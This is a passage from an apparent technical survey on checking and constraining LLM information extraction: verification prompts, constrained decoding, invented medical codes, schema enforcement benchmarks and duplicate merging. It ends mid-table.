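A second call to a language model can judge meaning, which a text search can't. The model receives the source and one item, and returns a verdict, usually "yes" or "no". The system then removes the items that get a "no".

*GPT-NER* (2023) introduced a version of this check, called self-verification, because GPT-3 often labelled words as entities when they were not. In one example, GPT-3 labels "Hendrix" as a location. A second prompt then asks whether the word is a location, and includes worked examples with "yes" and "no" answers. *Pushing the Limits of ChatGPT on NLP Tasks* (2023) illustrates the same method with the phrase "Hunan Office in Beijing". Hunan is a province, but here it is part of an office's name, so the answer to the second prompt should be "no".

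Later systems ask the model more directly about the evidence. *ODKE+* (2025) turns each extracted triple into a sentence and asks a model whether the passage supports it. For example, the triple (Steve Jobs, Work For, Apple) could become "Steve Jobs works for Apple". ChatExtract, which collects materials data from research papers, asks follow-up questions about each value. These questions suggest that the earlier answer may be wrong, which makes it easier for the model to withdraw it.

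Claire Wang's *Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets* (2026) is one of the few recent papers to compare results before and after such a check. Gemma 4 extracted people, places, organizations, dates and events from 214 difficult tweets, which contained 390 entities. It then confirmed or rejected each extracted entity, given the tweet and a definition of the entity type. Recall fell from 71.7% to 70.2%, while F1 changed by only 0.03 points. Precision must therefore have risen from about 64.2% to 65.4%, which corresponds to removing about 12 wrong entities and 6 correct ones.

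The small change in F1 follows from how F1 works. It can also be written as

F1 = 2 × correct items returned / (items returned + items in the answer key).

Removing items therefore raises F1 only if the share of correct items among those removed is less than half the current F1. Gemma's F1 was about 0.68, so the break-even point was about 34%, and about a third of the removed entities were correct. The break-even point would be 45% for a list with an F1 of 0.90 and 20% for one with an F1 of 0.40. A weak extractor thus needs a more selective checker than a strong one, at least if precision and recall matter equally.

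Gemma's extraction prompt already contained the definitions and 40 similar examples, so the second question added little new information. A check might help more after a simpler prompt, but it can also reduce recall more than it did here. In *Generative AI for Named Entity Recognition in Low-Resource Language Nepali*, Neupane, Chapagain and colleagues (2025) found that self-verification with GPT-4o on news articles raised precision but sharply reduced recall for dates.

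After its text check, *RATE* tests whether each phrase is a technology. DeepSeek-V3, the model that proposed the phrases, receives each one again with the paper's title, abstract and keywords, along with four scholarly definitions of technology. It answers yes or no and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. The system keeps only phrases with a "yes" and a confidence above 6.

On 70 papers, the final lists had a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 88.5%, compared with 39.2% and 85.5% for a fine-tuned tagger. Mirhosseini and colleagues give no scores for the lists before the definition test, so the improvement over the tagger may come mostly from a better extractor. The definition test also checks whether a phrase is relevant more than whether the abstract supports it. It should remove a phrase that occurs in the abstract but is not a technology, but a hallucinated technology could still meet all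 four definitions.

The lack of recall figures is a wider problem. In *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 117 publications on extracting data from medical studies. They found that reporting quality declined with the arrival of large language models, especially for quantitative results such as recall. Without recall figures from before and after a check, a reader can't tell how many correct items the check removed.

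### Four items and two checks

The advertisement for a van driver with customers in Kraków shows how the two kinds of check work together. Suppose a model returns four skills, each with a quote. Suppose also that the employer wants someone who can drive a forklift but forgot to say so. Forklift driving is then a real requirement that the advertisement doesn't support.

The support check has two versions. The strict version accepts only what the quote states, while the other also accepts what a careful reader would infer. The table shows the results if both work as intended.

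| Item | Quote from the model | Quote search | Strict support check | Check that allows inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taking orders | "take phone orders" | found | yes | yes |
| Polish | "our customers in Kraków" | found | no | yes |
| forklift driving | "forklift licence an advantage" | not found | not needed | not needed |
| Excel | "the office does the invoices in Excel" | found | no | no |

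Two of the four items are correct, so precision starts at 0.50. The quote search removes forklift driving, which raises precision to 0.67. Adding the strict check removes both Excel and Polish, which raises precision to 1 but halves recall. Using the check that allows inference instead removes only Excel, so precision and recall are both 1.

This check would be harder in practice. The model might support forklift driving with a genuine quote, "lift 25 kg flour sacks". The checker would then have to accept Polish because the customers are in Kraków, but reject forklift driving although the job involves heavy sacks. The advertisement states neither skill, and the study of implicit information showed that people and language models often disagree about such inferences. The model might also give no quote for Polish, since the advertisement never mentions it, and the search would then reject a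 correct item.

If a system must extract items that the text only implies, it could mark them as inferences and send them to a reviewer instead of requiring a quote for each one.

### Genuine quotes that support too little

A quote is often relevant but supports only part of a claim. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98.0% of the claims by Claude Opus 5 had a genuine quote, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. For GPT-5.4, the shares were 98.3% and 75.6%. In one example, Claude wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy. The quote recommended discussing aspirin but did not mention the 12th week.

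Most of the missing evidence was elsewhere in the guidelines. When another model searched the sections that Claude had read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Rejecting every claim with an incomplete quote would therefore remove many claims that the source supports. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also asked models for quotes that support every part of a claim, which helped most of them somewhat. A language model judged whether claims were supported, but it agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 and 0.81).

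These figures probably overstate the problem for lists, because an item in a list is usually a single value, while a sentence of clinical advice may contain a drug, a dose, a starting date and a reason. Jeff Wang checked 100 trait values against their quotes and found that every quote supported its value, which puts the true share of supported values above about 96% with 95% confidence. However, he was the only judge and had built the system. The sample also left out the traits where errors matter most, such as whether a plant is poisonous to people or pets.

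Long records are more like clinical advice, in that a quote may support only part of them. A single quote for a delivery record, for example, may confirm the product and the weight but not the day. Requiring a separate quote for each field makes such gaps easier to detect, but it also makes the output longer and gives the model more chances to misquote.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

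A checking model may accept a wrong item for the same reason the extractor returned it. Qian had two models check whether the items they had extracted were related to the attack in the report. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted 93.3% of the correct items and 92.5% of the false positives that the report mentioned, so it was treating almost anything in the report as part of the attack. GLM-5.3-Flash did much better, accepting 87.1% of the correct items and 50.1% of the false positives.

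The table estimates what these checks would do to each model's list of hacker groups, assuming that the same rates apply to them.

| Model | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

DeepSeek's check would remove some correct groups and gain almost nothing. GLM's check would be worthwhile for most purposes, but it would remove about one in eight of the correct groups GLM had found. Using a different model as the checker does not guarantee an improvement. Qian also tried an outside verifier, and its value depended on whether its relevance criteria matched those of the answer key.

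Checkers can also rely on what they learned in training instead of the source text. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) finds that fact-checking models may keep their verdict when the evidence is missing, and proposes training them on cases with the evidence removed. Without this training, one score for dependence on the evidence fell from 99.06 to about 11 on FEVER, a standard fact-checking dataset, although ordinary fact-checking performance stayed fairly stable. A checker that relies on its training could approve the hacker group's country because it learned the same fact as the extractor. Normal accuracy tests would not reveal this problem, so a better test is to delete the supporting passage and see whether the verdict changes.

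More precise instructions can help. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) examines models that check whether a page of a court decision supports a legal claim. The models sometimes accepted a page just because it was on the same topic, missed that a quote was not there, or made up a reason why the page supported the claim. A revised prompt instructed the model to assess the specific page, look for the quoted words, and say that the page "expressly states" something only if the words or a close paraphrase appear there. It also included an example of a related but wrong page.

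With this prompt, the models caught 9.7 to 27.8 percentage points more of the difficult wrong citations on one dataset and 6.5 to 35.5 points more on another. GPT-5 improved by 14.1 points on cases with a direct quote and by 10.5 points on those without one, so the prompt did more than make the model search for matching words. The same instructions could work for list extraction, but banning anything beyond a close paraphrase would also exclude implied items such as Polish.

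All these checks assume that the source text is correct. In Jeff Wang's dataset, another language model had written the descriptions of the plants and animals. If a description wrongly calls a plant harmless to cats, a genuine quote can support the extracted value even though it is dangerous to rely on.

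## Fixed vocabularies and output schemas

A developer can restrict what the model writes instead of checking items afterwards. For example, software can allow only official skill names in a list, or only a date where a form needs one. These limits produce output that a database will accept, but a permitted name or a well-formed date can still be wrong.

### Constrained decoding

In constrained decoding, software removes some of the possible next tokens before the model picks one. It first turns the list of labels, or the schema, into a grammar, which is a set of rules for what may follow the text written so far. As Ferguson and colleagues explain, the grammar then restricts which tokens are valid at each step. The software sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest until they add up to 1. If A is the set of valid tokens and p(t) is the model's own probability for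 token t, the new probability of a valid token is

q(t) = p(t) / Σ p(a), summed over all tokens a in A.

Suppose a model is labelling the van driver's task of taking phone orders. Without a constraint, it would probably write "telesales", which is not in the permitted set. The set contains the correct label, "taking orders", and an incorrect one, "telephone repair". The table traces the output with made-up probabilities, assuming the model always picks the most likely valid token.

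| Step | Model's own probabilities | Valid tokens | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "tele" 0.60, "taking" 0.30 | "tele", "taking" and the openings of other permitted names | "tele" |
| 2 | "sales" 0.97, "phone" 0.02 | "phone" | "phone" |
| 3 | "orders" 0.80, "repair" 0.05 | "repair" | "repair" |

The constraint replaces the invented label with a valid but wrong one. In step 2 the model gives "phone" a probability of only 0.02, but no other token is valid, so renormalizing raises it to 0.02 / 0.02 = 1. A program that compares labels with the permitted set would have caught "telesales", but it will accept "telephone repair", just as it would accept the real but unsupported ESCO skills described earlier.

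The model goes wrong because it generates "tele" before the constraint rules out "telesales". It gives the whole label "telephone repair" a probability of only 0.60 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.0006. If "orders" follows "taking" with a probability of 0.90, "taking orders" has a probability of 0.27, which is 450 times as high. Scoring every permitted name in full would therefore produce the correct label. This is practical for 20 labels but slow for the nearly 14,000 in ESCO. Adding "none of these" to the permitted set would help only if the model generated it in step 1, because it is no longer valid after "tele".

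### Invented medical codes

Many medical databases use SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary in which every clinical concept has a numeric code. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models invent such codes. The study tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hospital discharge summaries, without constrained decoding. Newer versions of all three models were in use by August 2026.

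In one version of the test, the models found the clinical phrases themselves and wrote a code for each. In another, they received the correct phrases and only had to supply the codes. A code counted as invented if it was not in the March 2025 US edition of SNOMED CT, which was current during the experiments.

| Model | Invented, model finds the phrases | Invented, phrases given | Correct codes, phrases given |
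|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.6% | 14.3% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 13.6% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% | 19.3% | 38.8% |

The paper's headline range, 20% to 55%, is higher because it counts each distinct code only once. Most invented codes appeared only a few times each, so they make up a larger share of the distinct codes than of the whole output. The lower figures in the table are more relevant to someone importing the output into a database.

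Nearly all the invented codes were malformed. A SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and the models usually got it wrong. A simple program could therefore reject most invented codes without consulting the official list. Unlike the quote searches in the previous section, this filter removes no correct items, because a code that doesn't exist can't be correct.

The filter would not help much, however, because invented codes made up only a fifth to a third of each model's errors. The rest were real codes for the wrong concept. With the invented codes removed, 34.8% of GPT-5.2's remaining codes for the given phrases were correct, compared with 52.4% for Opus and 48.1% for Sonnet.

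Some codes were valid only in another setting. Between 3.6% and 4.7% of the distinct codes were SNOMED CT codes that were no longer active. Others came from extensions that organizations such as the UK's National Health Service maintain for their own use. GPT-5.2 also tended to answer with codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. For "MCV", a measure of red blood cell size, it sometimes gave the correct LOINC code, which must be translated before it can be used in a SNOMED CT field.

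### Why finding the phrases is not enough

Models might invent codes mainly because they pick out phrases that have no code. When a model labels an ordinary word as a clinical finding, there is no valid code for it to output. If this is the main cause, picking out phrases more accurately would solve much of the problem.

Born and colleagues took the 100 phrases for which each model most often invented codes and checked whether the answer key gave any code to an identical phrase. When the models found the phrases themselves, the key had a code for 66% to 75% of the phrases. When the models also had to give character positions, it had a code for 50% to 81%. So for at least half of the phrases, a valid code was available and the model still made one up. Many of the phrases were common abbreviations from blood tests, such as "RDW" and "MCHC".

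When the models were given the phrases, the share of invented codes rose slightly instead of falling, which supports the same conclusion. The prompts may explain the rise. The prompt with given phrases required a code for every phrase, whereas models that found the phrases themselves could skip difficult ones. The prompt that asked for character positions also let them write a row of zeros when they were unsure. The comparison therefore does not show that correct phrases make models invent more codes. A fairer test would give the models the phrases and let them leave some uncoded.

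Invented codes were very slightly more frequent for rare concepts (a correlation of −0.04 between concept frequency and invention) and somewhat more frequent for very specific ones (0.09), so developers can't avoid the problem by having people check only the rare codes.

### Looking codes up

In a third version of the test, the models chose codes from search results instead of writing them from memory. The models listed the phrases, a program used embeddings to find the five official concept names closest to each phrase, and the models picked from those five. Invented codes almost disappeared, with none from GPT-5.2 and one from each of the two Claude models. These two errors were possible because the prompt told the models to choose from the candidates but no software enforced it.

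The effect on accuracy is much less clear. The table compares written and looked-up codes, and also includes KIRI, a dictionary-based system that won an earlier competition on these summaries. For each concept, the overlap score is the number of characters that both the system and the answer key assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. These scores are then averaged over concepts.

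| System | Precision | Recall | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, writing codes | 72.3% | 45.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2, looking them up | 15.6% | 23.3% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, writing codes | 68.5% | 55.3% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, looking them up | 20.4% | 25.5% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing codes | 72.2% | 31.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, looking them up | 19.6% | 25.2% | 14.1% |
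| KIRI | 77.3% | 77.9% | 50.5% |

Looking codes up made the results far worse when measured by precision and recall, and Born and colleagues conclude that it severely limits recall. But it improved the overlap score, as well as a version of that score that gives partial credit for related concepts, which was 41% to 45% with lookup and 17% to 27% without.

The 72% precision for written codes is hard to reconcile with the earlier results, in which GPT-5.2 gave the right code for only 30% of the given phrases. Precision that high would mean that the model skipped most of the hard phrases, or that the scorer gave credit for finding a phrase even if its code was wrong. The claim that looking codes up lowers accuracy therefore needs more evidence than this table.

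A poor search can cause omissions, because the model can't choose a code that is missing from its five candidates. An abbreviation such as "MCH" probably has little in common with the full official name. KIRI's results suggest that search can be more accurate than this, though KIRI, unlike the language models, had trained on 204 summaries with the same kind of labels.

The answer key also favours Emtelligent, the medical software company where Born and colleagues work, because they used its product to add labels to the key. They acknowledge that this biases the accuracy comparison towards their own system, so the table omits that comparison. The counts of invented codes are more reliable because anyone can check a code against the published vocabulary.

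Constrained decoding would have eliminated the remaining invented codes, but it is risky when a model writes numbers from memory. The codes for the left half of the body and for a blood bicarbonate test both begin with 31. A model that starts writing a nonexistent code could easily be forced to finish with a real one that has an unrelated meaning. It is safer to search for candidate codes first and then limit the model to those, with an option to reject them all.

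### Required and nullable fields

Schemas create a similar problem when the text has no value for a field. In JSON Schema, the usual format for describing such forms, a "required" field must appear in the output, and a separate setting determines whether its value may be null. When information is missing, a model can therefore omit a field that isn't required or return null for a field that allows it.

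| Field | What the model can do if the text gives no value |
|---|---|
| required, null not allowed | write some value |
| required, null allowed | write null |
| optional, null not allowed | leave the field out |
| optional, null allowed | write null or leave the field out |

Suppose a schema for job advertisements requires a start date and doesn't allow null, but an advertisement for a van driver gives no date. If constrained decoding enforces the schema, the model can't output null and has to write a date. A required choice between "full-time" and "part-time" would also force the model to guess when the advertisement doesn't say, unless the schema offered "not stated".

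Making the field required but nullable is usually better. The model can abstain, and an explicit null shows that it did not skip the field, whereas a missing field may be an oversight. The disadvantage is that a model that abstains readily may write null for values that a careful reader could infer.

A nullable field lets a model abstain but does not ensure that it will. In Usman's experiment, most of the small open models kept inventing reactions even when they could return null. None of the benchmarks below compares the same schema with and without nullable fields, so Usman's results are the most direct evidence on this point.

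### When the provider rejects the schema

Contextual AI's ExtractBench, which Ferguson and colleagues released in February 2026, tested whether enforcing a schema improves extraction from 35 PDFs. Six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first received the schema in the prompt and returned valid output in 107 of 210 attempts (51%). With the providers' structured output modes, which use constrained decoding, the number fell to 77 (37%).

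Valid outputs can fall because the method guarantees validity only if the provider accepts the schema. Each provider supports only part of JSON Schema and may refuse schemas that are too large or complex. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs when it was included as text in the prompt. This accounts for 26 of the net loss of 30. On the other four document types, valid outputs fell from 81 to 77 out of 168.

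That small overall change combines opposite effects in different models. The two Claude models lost all seven of their valid outputs on research papers, while the Google and OpenAI models had a net gain of three. No model produced valid output in either mode for the financial filings, which have 369 fields.

Enforcement could still make the extracted values less accurate. The table shows the share of fields each model got right on two types of document. An invalid output scores zero on every field.

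| Model | Credit agreements, schema in prompt | Credit agreements, structured mode | Research papers, schema in prompt | Research papers, structured mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6% | 88.5% | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 83.8% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 83.1% | 6.2% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 70.0% | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
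| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% | 0.0% |

Ferguson and colleagues point to GPT-5's drop on credit agreements and suggest that keeping to the grammar may leave the model less capacity for the document. But the same model improved by 32 points on research papers, and GPT-5.2 by 45. Across credit agreements, research papers and sports results, the four Google and OpenAI models improved in seven of twelve comparisons and got worse in four. GPT-5's drop could also have a simpler cause, since two invalid outputs out of ten would lower its score by about as much. (Claude's zeros on credit agreements come from a 100-page limit on PDF files.)

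The evidence for a general loss of accuracy is therefore weak. Schema rejection is a real problem, but developers can detect it immediately. They can split a large schema into smaller ones, or put it in the prompt and check the output afterwards.

Very large schemas had become more manageable by July 2026, when Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues published their own ExtractBench, which includes US tax returns with over 1,300 fields. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model the researchers ran themselves with constrained decoding, completed all 35 documents with more than 150 fields, with an average F1 of 87.8%. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reached 90.3% with GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which they used through Google's structured output mode, returned nothing for any of the 35, even where the schema had only 152 fields. Qwen's results suggest that the limit comes from the provider's service rather than constrained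 decoding itself.

### Fewer missing values, more wrong ones

In *LLMStructBench* (February 2026), Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner examined which errors change when software enforces a schema. They tested 22 open models and GPT-4o on 995 emails, such as requests for sick leave or equipment loans. They compared results when the schema was only included in the prompt with results when software also enforced it.

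| Total across the models | Schema in prompt | Schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Completely correct outputs | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Missing values or fields | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Unusable outputs | 1,597 | 18 |

Enforcement nearly eliminated unusable outputs and more than halved missing information, but it raised the number of wrong values by almost half. Some of this increase is probably harmless, because mistakes in unusable outputs could not be counted until enforcement made those outputs readable.

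This can't explain the results for GPT-4o, which seldom returned unusable output even without enforcement. With enforcement, the number of its outputs with a missing value fell from about 44 to 28, while the number with a wrong value rose from about 456 to 544. Many of these errors may have been minor, since a difference in wording could count as a wrong value. Still, a developer who measured only missing values would have concluded that enforcement improved the results.

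The emails also contained a value for every field in the schema. The benchmark therefore separates wrong values from missing ones, but it doesn't show how often models fill in a field that should be blank.

A test on insurance claims from August 2026 comes slightly closer. In *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026) had several models extract records from claim documents. They do not count invented and missing values separately, but precision and recall show whether a model returns too many values or too few. Both measures have the number of correct values as their numerator, so dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of returned values to values in the answer key.

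| System | Precision | Recall | Values returned per 100 in the key | Claims with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.2% | 97.6% | 102.5 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7% | 96.4% | 99.7 | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.1% | 95.0% | 97.9 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6% | 96.7% | 99.1 | 62% |
| xmemory with a checking model | 97.4% | 97.7% | 100.3 | 63% |

On balance, Sonnet returned slightly too many values and GPT-5.5 slightly too few. The ratio shows only the net effect, because an invented value in one field can cancel out a missing value in another. All the models came close to 100, so neither over-filling nor omission was common in this test.

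Even so, most claims had at least one error for every model except Gemini. Small error rates add up in long records. If each of 20 fields has a 97% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole record is right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. Many records can therefore need correction even when the field-level score is high.

Petrov and colleagues sell xmemory, the top-ranked system. It first determines which fields the text mentions and then extracts their values, with instructions to write null for any date the text does not give. Without the checking model, xmemory got 50% of claims completely right, fewer than Gemini did in a single pass. With that model, xmemory led Gemini by one percentage point, less than the variation between runs.

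### Blank fields and long lists

The ExtractBench of Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues does include fields that should stay blank. It covers 370 business documents (4,869 pages), including many scanned forms. Annotators checked 16,534 values on these forms and marked a location for about 84% of them. Most of the rest were blank fields, which gave the systems many chances to invent a value.

The researchers describe invented values in blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms, but they do not count these errors separately. Their scores combine them with misread values and rejected schemas. In one of their examples, a statement of medical payments, each claim has a status but the individual services do not. Datalab, a commercial system, copied "APPROVES" from a claim into the blank status field of the service below it. GPT-5.4 Nano filled the same field with part of a section heading,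 despite an instruction in its prompt to use null for fields not in the document. Both values occur in the document, so searching it for the exact words would not have caught either error.

Long documents had the opposite problem. The table gives precision and recall by length, from runs in June and July 2026.

| System | Up to 10 pages: precision / recall | 11–50 pages: precision / recall | Over 50 pages: precision / recall |
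|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 77.4% / 78.2% | 80.3% / 75.5% | 71.2% / 33.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.2% / 87.7% | 75.1% / 69.3% | 83.7% / 26.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 96.0% / 95.5% | 93.6% / 90.2% | 94.0% / 78.6% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.2% / 90.2% | 79.8% / 78.9% | 89.4% / 87.5% |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6% / 96.5% | 94.0% / 92.8% | 94.3% / 94.5% |

On documents longer than 50 pages, most of what Gemini returned was correct, but it left out almost three quarters of the values. It typically stopped partway through long lists, despite a prompt to include every row. On the 12 documents with tables of more than a thousand rows, its average F1 was 1.5%. Claude Code scored 87.8% on the same documents. It is a coding agent, so it can write a program to read the rows instead of writing out each one.

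A schema therefore does little to prevent omissions in long lists. An output with 50 of 3,000 records can still be valid, because a schema usually does not specify how many records the document contains. Developers can count the rows separately or process the document in parts, but splitting a table between pages can lose or repeat records. The long-document results come from only 20 documents, so small differences between the better systems are weak evidence of which is best.

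Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaExtract, the top-ranked system. LlamaExtract's most expensive version had an overall F1 of 95.6%, against 93.6% for Codex. The main comparison used GPT-5.4 Nano, a small, cheap model, to represent OpenAI's models without an agent. In an appendix, GPT-5.5 scored 88.7% with a single request, compared with 74.9% for Nano. The researchers also ran Codex at a low reasoning setting, so its score may understate what it can do.

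### Finding the value on the page

The benchmark also tested whether systems could show where each value came from. For word-level grounding, a system had to return the correct value and draw a box around it on the page. The overlap between its box and the annotators' box had to be at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. LlamaExtract Agentic Plus had the best F1, at only 46.4%. It scored 84.9% when systems needed to give only the correct page.

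The word-level test is so strict about position that a box of exactly the right size fails if it is more than a third of its width too far to the side, even though a reviewer would easily find the value. The low score therefore does not mean that more than half of the values lacked support. The page-level score shows that the system usually identified the right page.

The general-purpose models and coding agents scored zero at both levels because they do not return positions by default, and the researchers did not ask them to. Their scores therefore do not measure how well they could have cited their sources. A developer using one of these models could still locate values through quotes, as described in the previous section, if the schema has a field for the quotes.

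## Finding and merging duplicate items

Checking items one at a time doesn't catch duplicates. In the van driver's list, "van driving" and "driving a van" are both supported by the advertisement and in the permitted set. A program has to compare the two names to detect the duplicate. Removing one of them loses no information, since the skill stays in the list under the other name. But names that look alike can mean different things, and merging them removes a correct item.

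### Where duplicates come from

Some vocabularies contain many overlapping labels, so a model that returns both "machine learning" and "utilise machine learning" from ESCO may have understood the sentence correctly. Without a fixed vocabulary, a model makes up overlapping names, such as "profession", "job" and "occupation" for one relation. In *Extract, Define, Canonicalize* (Zhang and Soh, 2024), GPT-3.5 extracted triples from 1,165 short texts and used 529 relation names, while the answer key has 159 different relations. The paper's full system returned about as many triples per text as the key contains, so most of the extra names were probably variants or narrower versions of relations already in use.

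Ranking is another cause of duplicates, because a ranker that scores each candidate by its fit with the document gives nearly equal scores to phrases with nearly the same meaning. *ONE2SET + Large Language Model* (Shao et al., 2024) gives the example of "safe problem" and "safe hazard", which receive similar ranks. A cutoff will then usually keep both or drop both. A more accurate ranker would not help, because the two phrases fit the document equally well.

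Duplicates also arise when a system extracts items passage by passage and joins the results. In one of the Skill-XL advertisements, the job title and a later sentence both call for data modelling. The annotator accepted "data models", "create data models" and "design database scheme" as names for the skill in both places, so a system could easily return one name for the title and another for the sentence. *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) describes the same problem in knowledge graphs (databases of entities linked by relations). A model may give one entity different identifiers in different passages, and the graph then contains it twice.

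Processing passages in parallel makes duplication worse. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, give the example of "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" arriving at the same moment. Neither is in the database yet, so the system finds no match for either and stores the city twice.

### Maximal marginal relevance

One older remedy builds the list one item at a time and penalizes candidates that resemble the items already in it. Search engines used this method, called maximal marginal relevance, to vary their results. *Simple Unsupervised Keyphrase Extraction using Sentence Embeddings* (Bennani-Smires, Musat and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to keyphrases. The paper's system, EmbedRank, ranks phrases by how close their embeddings are to the document's embedding. For one chemistry abstract, five of its top ten phrases covered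 only two ideas: "molecular equivalence number", its plural and "molecular equivalence indices" for one, and "topological shape" and "topological shapes" for the other.

With maximal marginal relevance, the next item is the candidate *c* with the highest value of

λ × sim(c, document) − (1 − λ) × max sim(c, s),

where *s* runs over the items already chosen. The first term rewards relevance and the second penalizes similarity to the closest item in the list. At λ = 1 only relevance counts, and at λ = 0 only variety does.

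The table works through three candidates for the van driver's advertisement with λ = 0.5 and made-up similarities. (EmbedRank first rescales the similarities so that both terms have equal weight at this setting.)

| Candidate | Similarity to the advertisement | Similarity to "van driving" | Value in round 1 | Value in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van driving | 0.80 | – | 0.40 | already chosen |
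| driving a van | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.39 | −0.085 |
| taking orders | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

In round 1 the list is empty, so there is no penalty and "van driving" scores highest. In round 2, "driving a van" scores 0.5 × 0.78 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.085, and "taking orders" scores 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. The second item on the list is therefore "taking orders", a new skill. With λ above about 0.81, the duplicate would have scored higher.

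The method only reorders the candidates, so a list of three would still include the duplicate. It can also favour hallucinations. Suppose a language model had added "beekeeping" to the candidates, with a similarity of 0.25 to the advertisement and 0.05 to every other skill. Its value in round 3 would be 0.10, ahead of "driving a van", so a list of three would contain an unsupported skill instead of a harmless duplicate. EmbedRank avoids this because it takes all its phrases from the document.

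In a user study with over 200 votes, people preferred the more varied keyphrases, even though these had a slightly lower F1 score. The scorer counted a keyphrase as correct only if it matched the annotators' wording, ignoring word endings, so listing several versions of a phrase probably gave the system more chances to match it. Choosing λ by F1 alone would therefore have produced the list that users liked less.

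### A selector that sees its earlier choices

Shao and colleagues divide keyphrase generation between two models. A small generator proposes many phrases, and a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B selects which to keep. They use two models because longer lists contain more correct phrases but have lower precision. When an earlier version of the generator produced 40 phrases instead of 5, its recall on phrases that occur in the document rose from 0.50 to 0.76, while precision fell from 0.34 to 0.18.

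The selector receives the document with a numbered list of candidates and writes one letter for each, T to keep it or F to discard it. If X is the prompt and lₜ is the letter for candidate *t*, the model computes

p(lₜ | X, l₁, …, lₜ₋₁).

The selector writes T or F for each phrase and can see the letters it has already written, which an ordinary scorer can't. When it reaches "safe hazard", it can reject the phrase because it has already marked "safe problem" T. It also can't invent a phrase, since it writes only T and F.

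The selector receives candidates in order of the generator's confidence, so it usually processes the better of two synonyms first. But in training the order was random, to make the model attend to the phrases instead of their positions. When the candidates came in random order at test time, a selector trained on a fixed order had an F1 of 0.264 on phrases that occur in the document, compared with 0.442 for one trained on random orders.

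The table shows how repetitive the lists were by *KPEval*'s two measures, which are the share of repeated words and the average similarity between phrases.

| List | Repeated words | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates from the generator | 0.406 | 0.198 |
| After scoring by a small model | 0.330 | 0.155 |
| After scoring by LLaMA | 0.247 | 0.149 |
| After keep-or-discard by LLaMA | 0.222 | 0.147 |
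| Answer key | 0.072 | 0.132 |

LLaMA greatly reduced repetition even as an ordinary scorer. Its scoring prompt also listed all the candidates, so the selector differs mainly in having access to its earlier choices, which accounts for only the last small drop in repetition, from 0.247 to 0.222. The selected lists still repeated words three times as often as the answer key. Some of the reduction may come from shorter lists, which have less room for repetition.

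On the KP20K dataset, F1 with the selector was 0.453 for phrases that occur in the document and 0.112 for absent phrases, compared with 0.429 and 0.084 with the small scorer. LLaMA scored 0.449 and 0.069 when it wrote the keyphrases itself, so the two-step design helped mainly with absent phrases. The selector's F1 fell to 0.441 and 0.089 when it wrote out the chosen phrases instead of their letters.

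These gains come from having both fewer duplicates and fewer irrelevant phrases, and Shao and colleagues do not separate the two effects. They also report F1 but not recall for the final lists, so how many correct phrases the selector discarded is unknown. GPT-4, with a few examples in its prompt, did worse as a selector on most of the datasets, but it had not been trained on the annotators' habits, and both models are now very old.

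### A label for every word

ConTeXT-match finds duplicates by comparing labels with the individual words of a sentence. Among the labels that score above the cutoff, it keeps each one that is the best match for at least one word. It measures a match by the dot product of the label and word vectors, which depends on their lengths as well as their directions.

Suppose the sentence is "Machine learning in Python" and three labels are above the cutoff. The dot products are made up.

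| Label | "Machine" | "learning" | "in" | "Python" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
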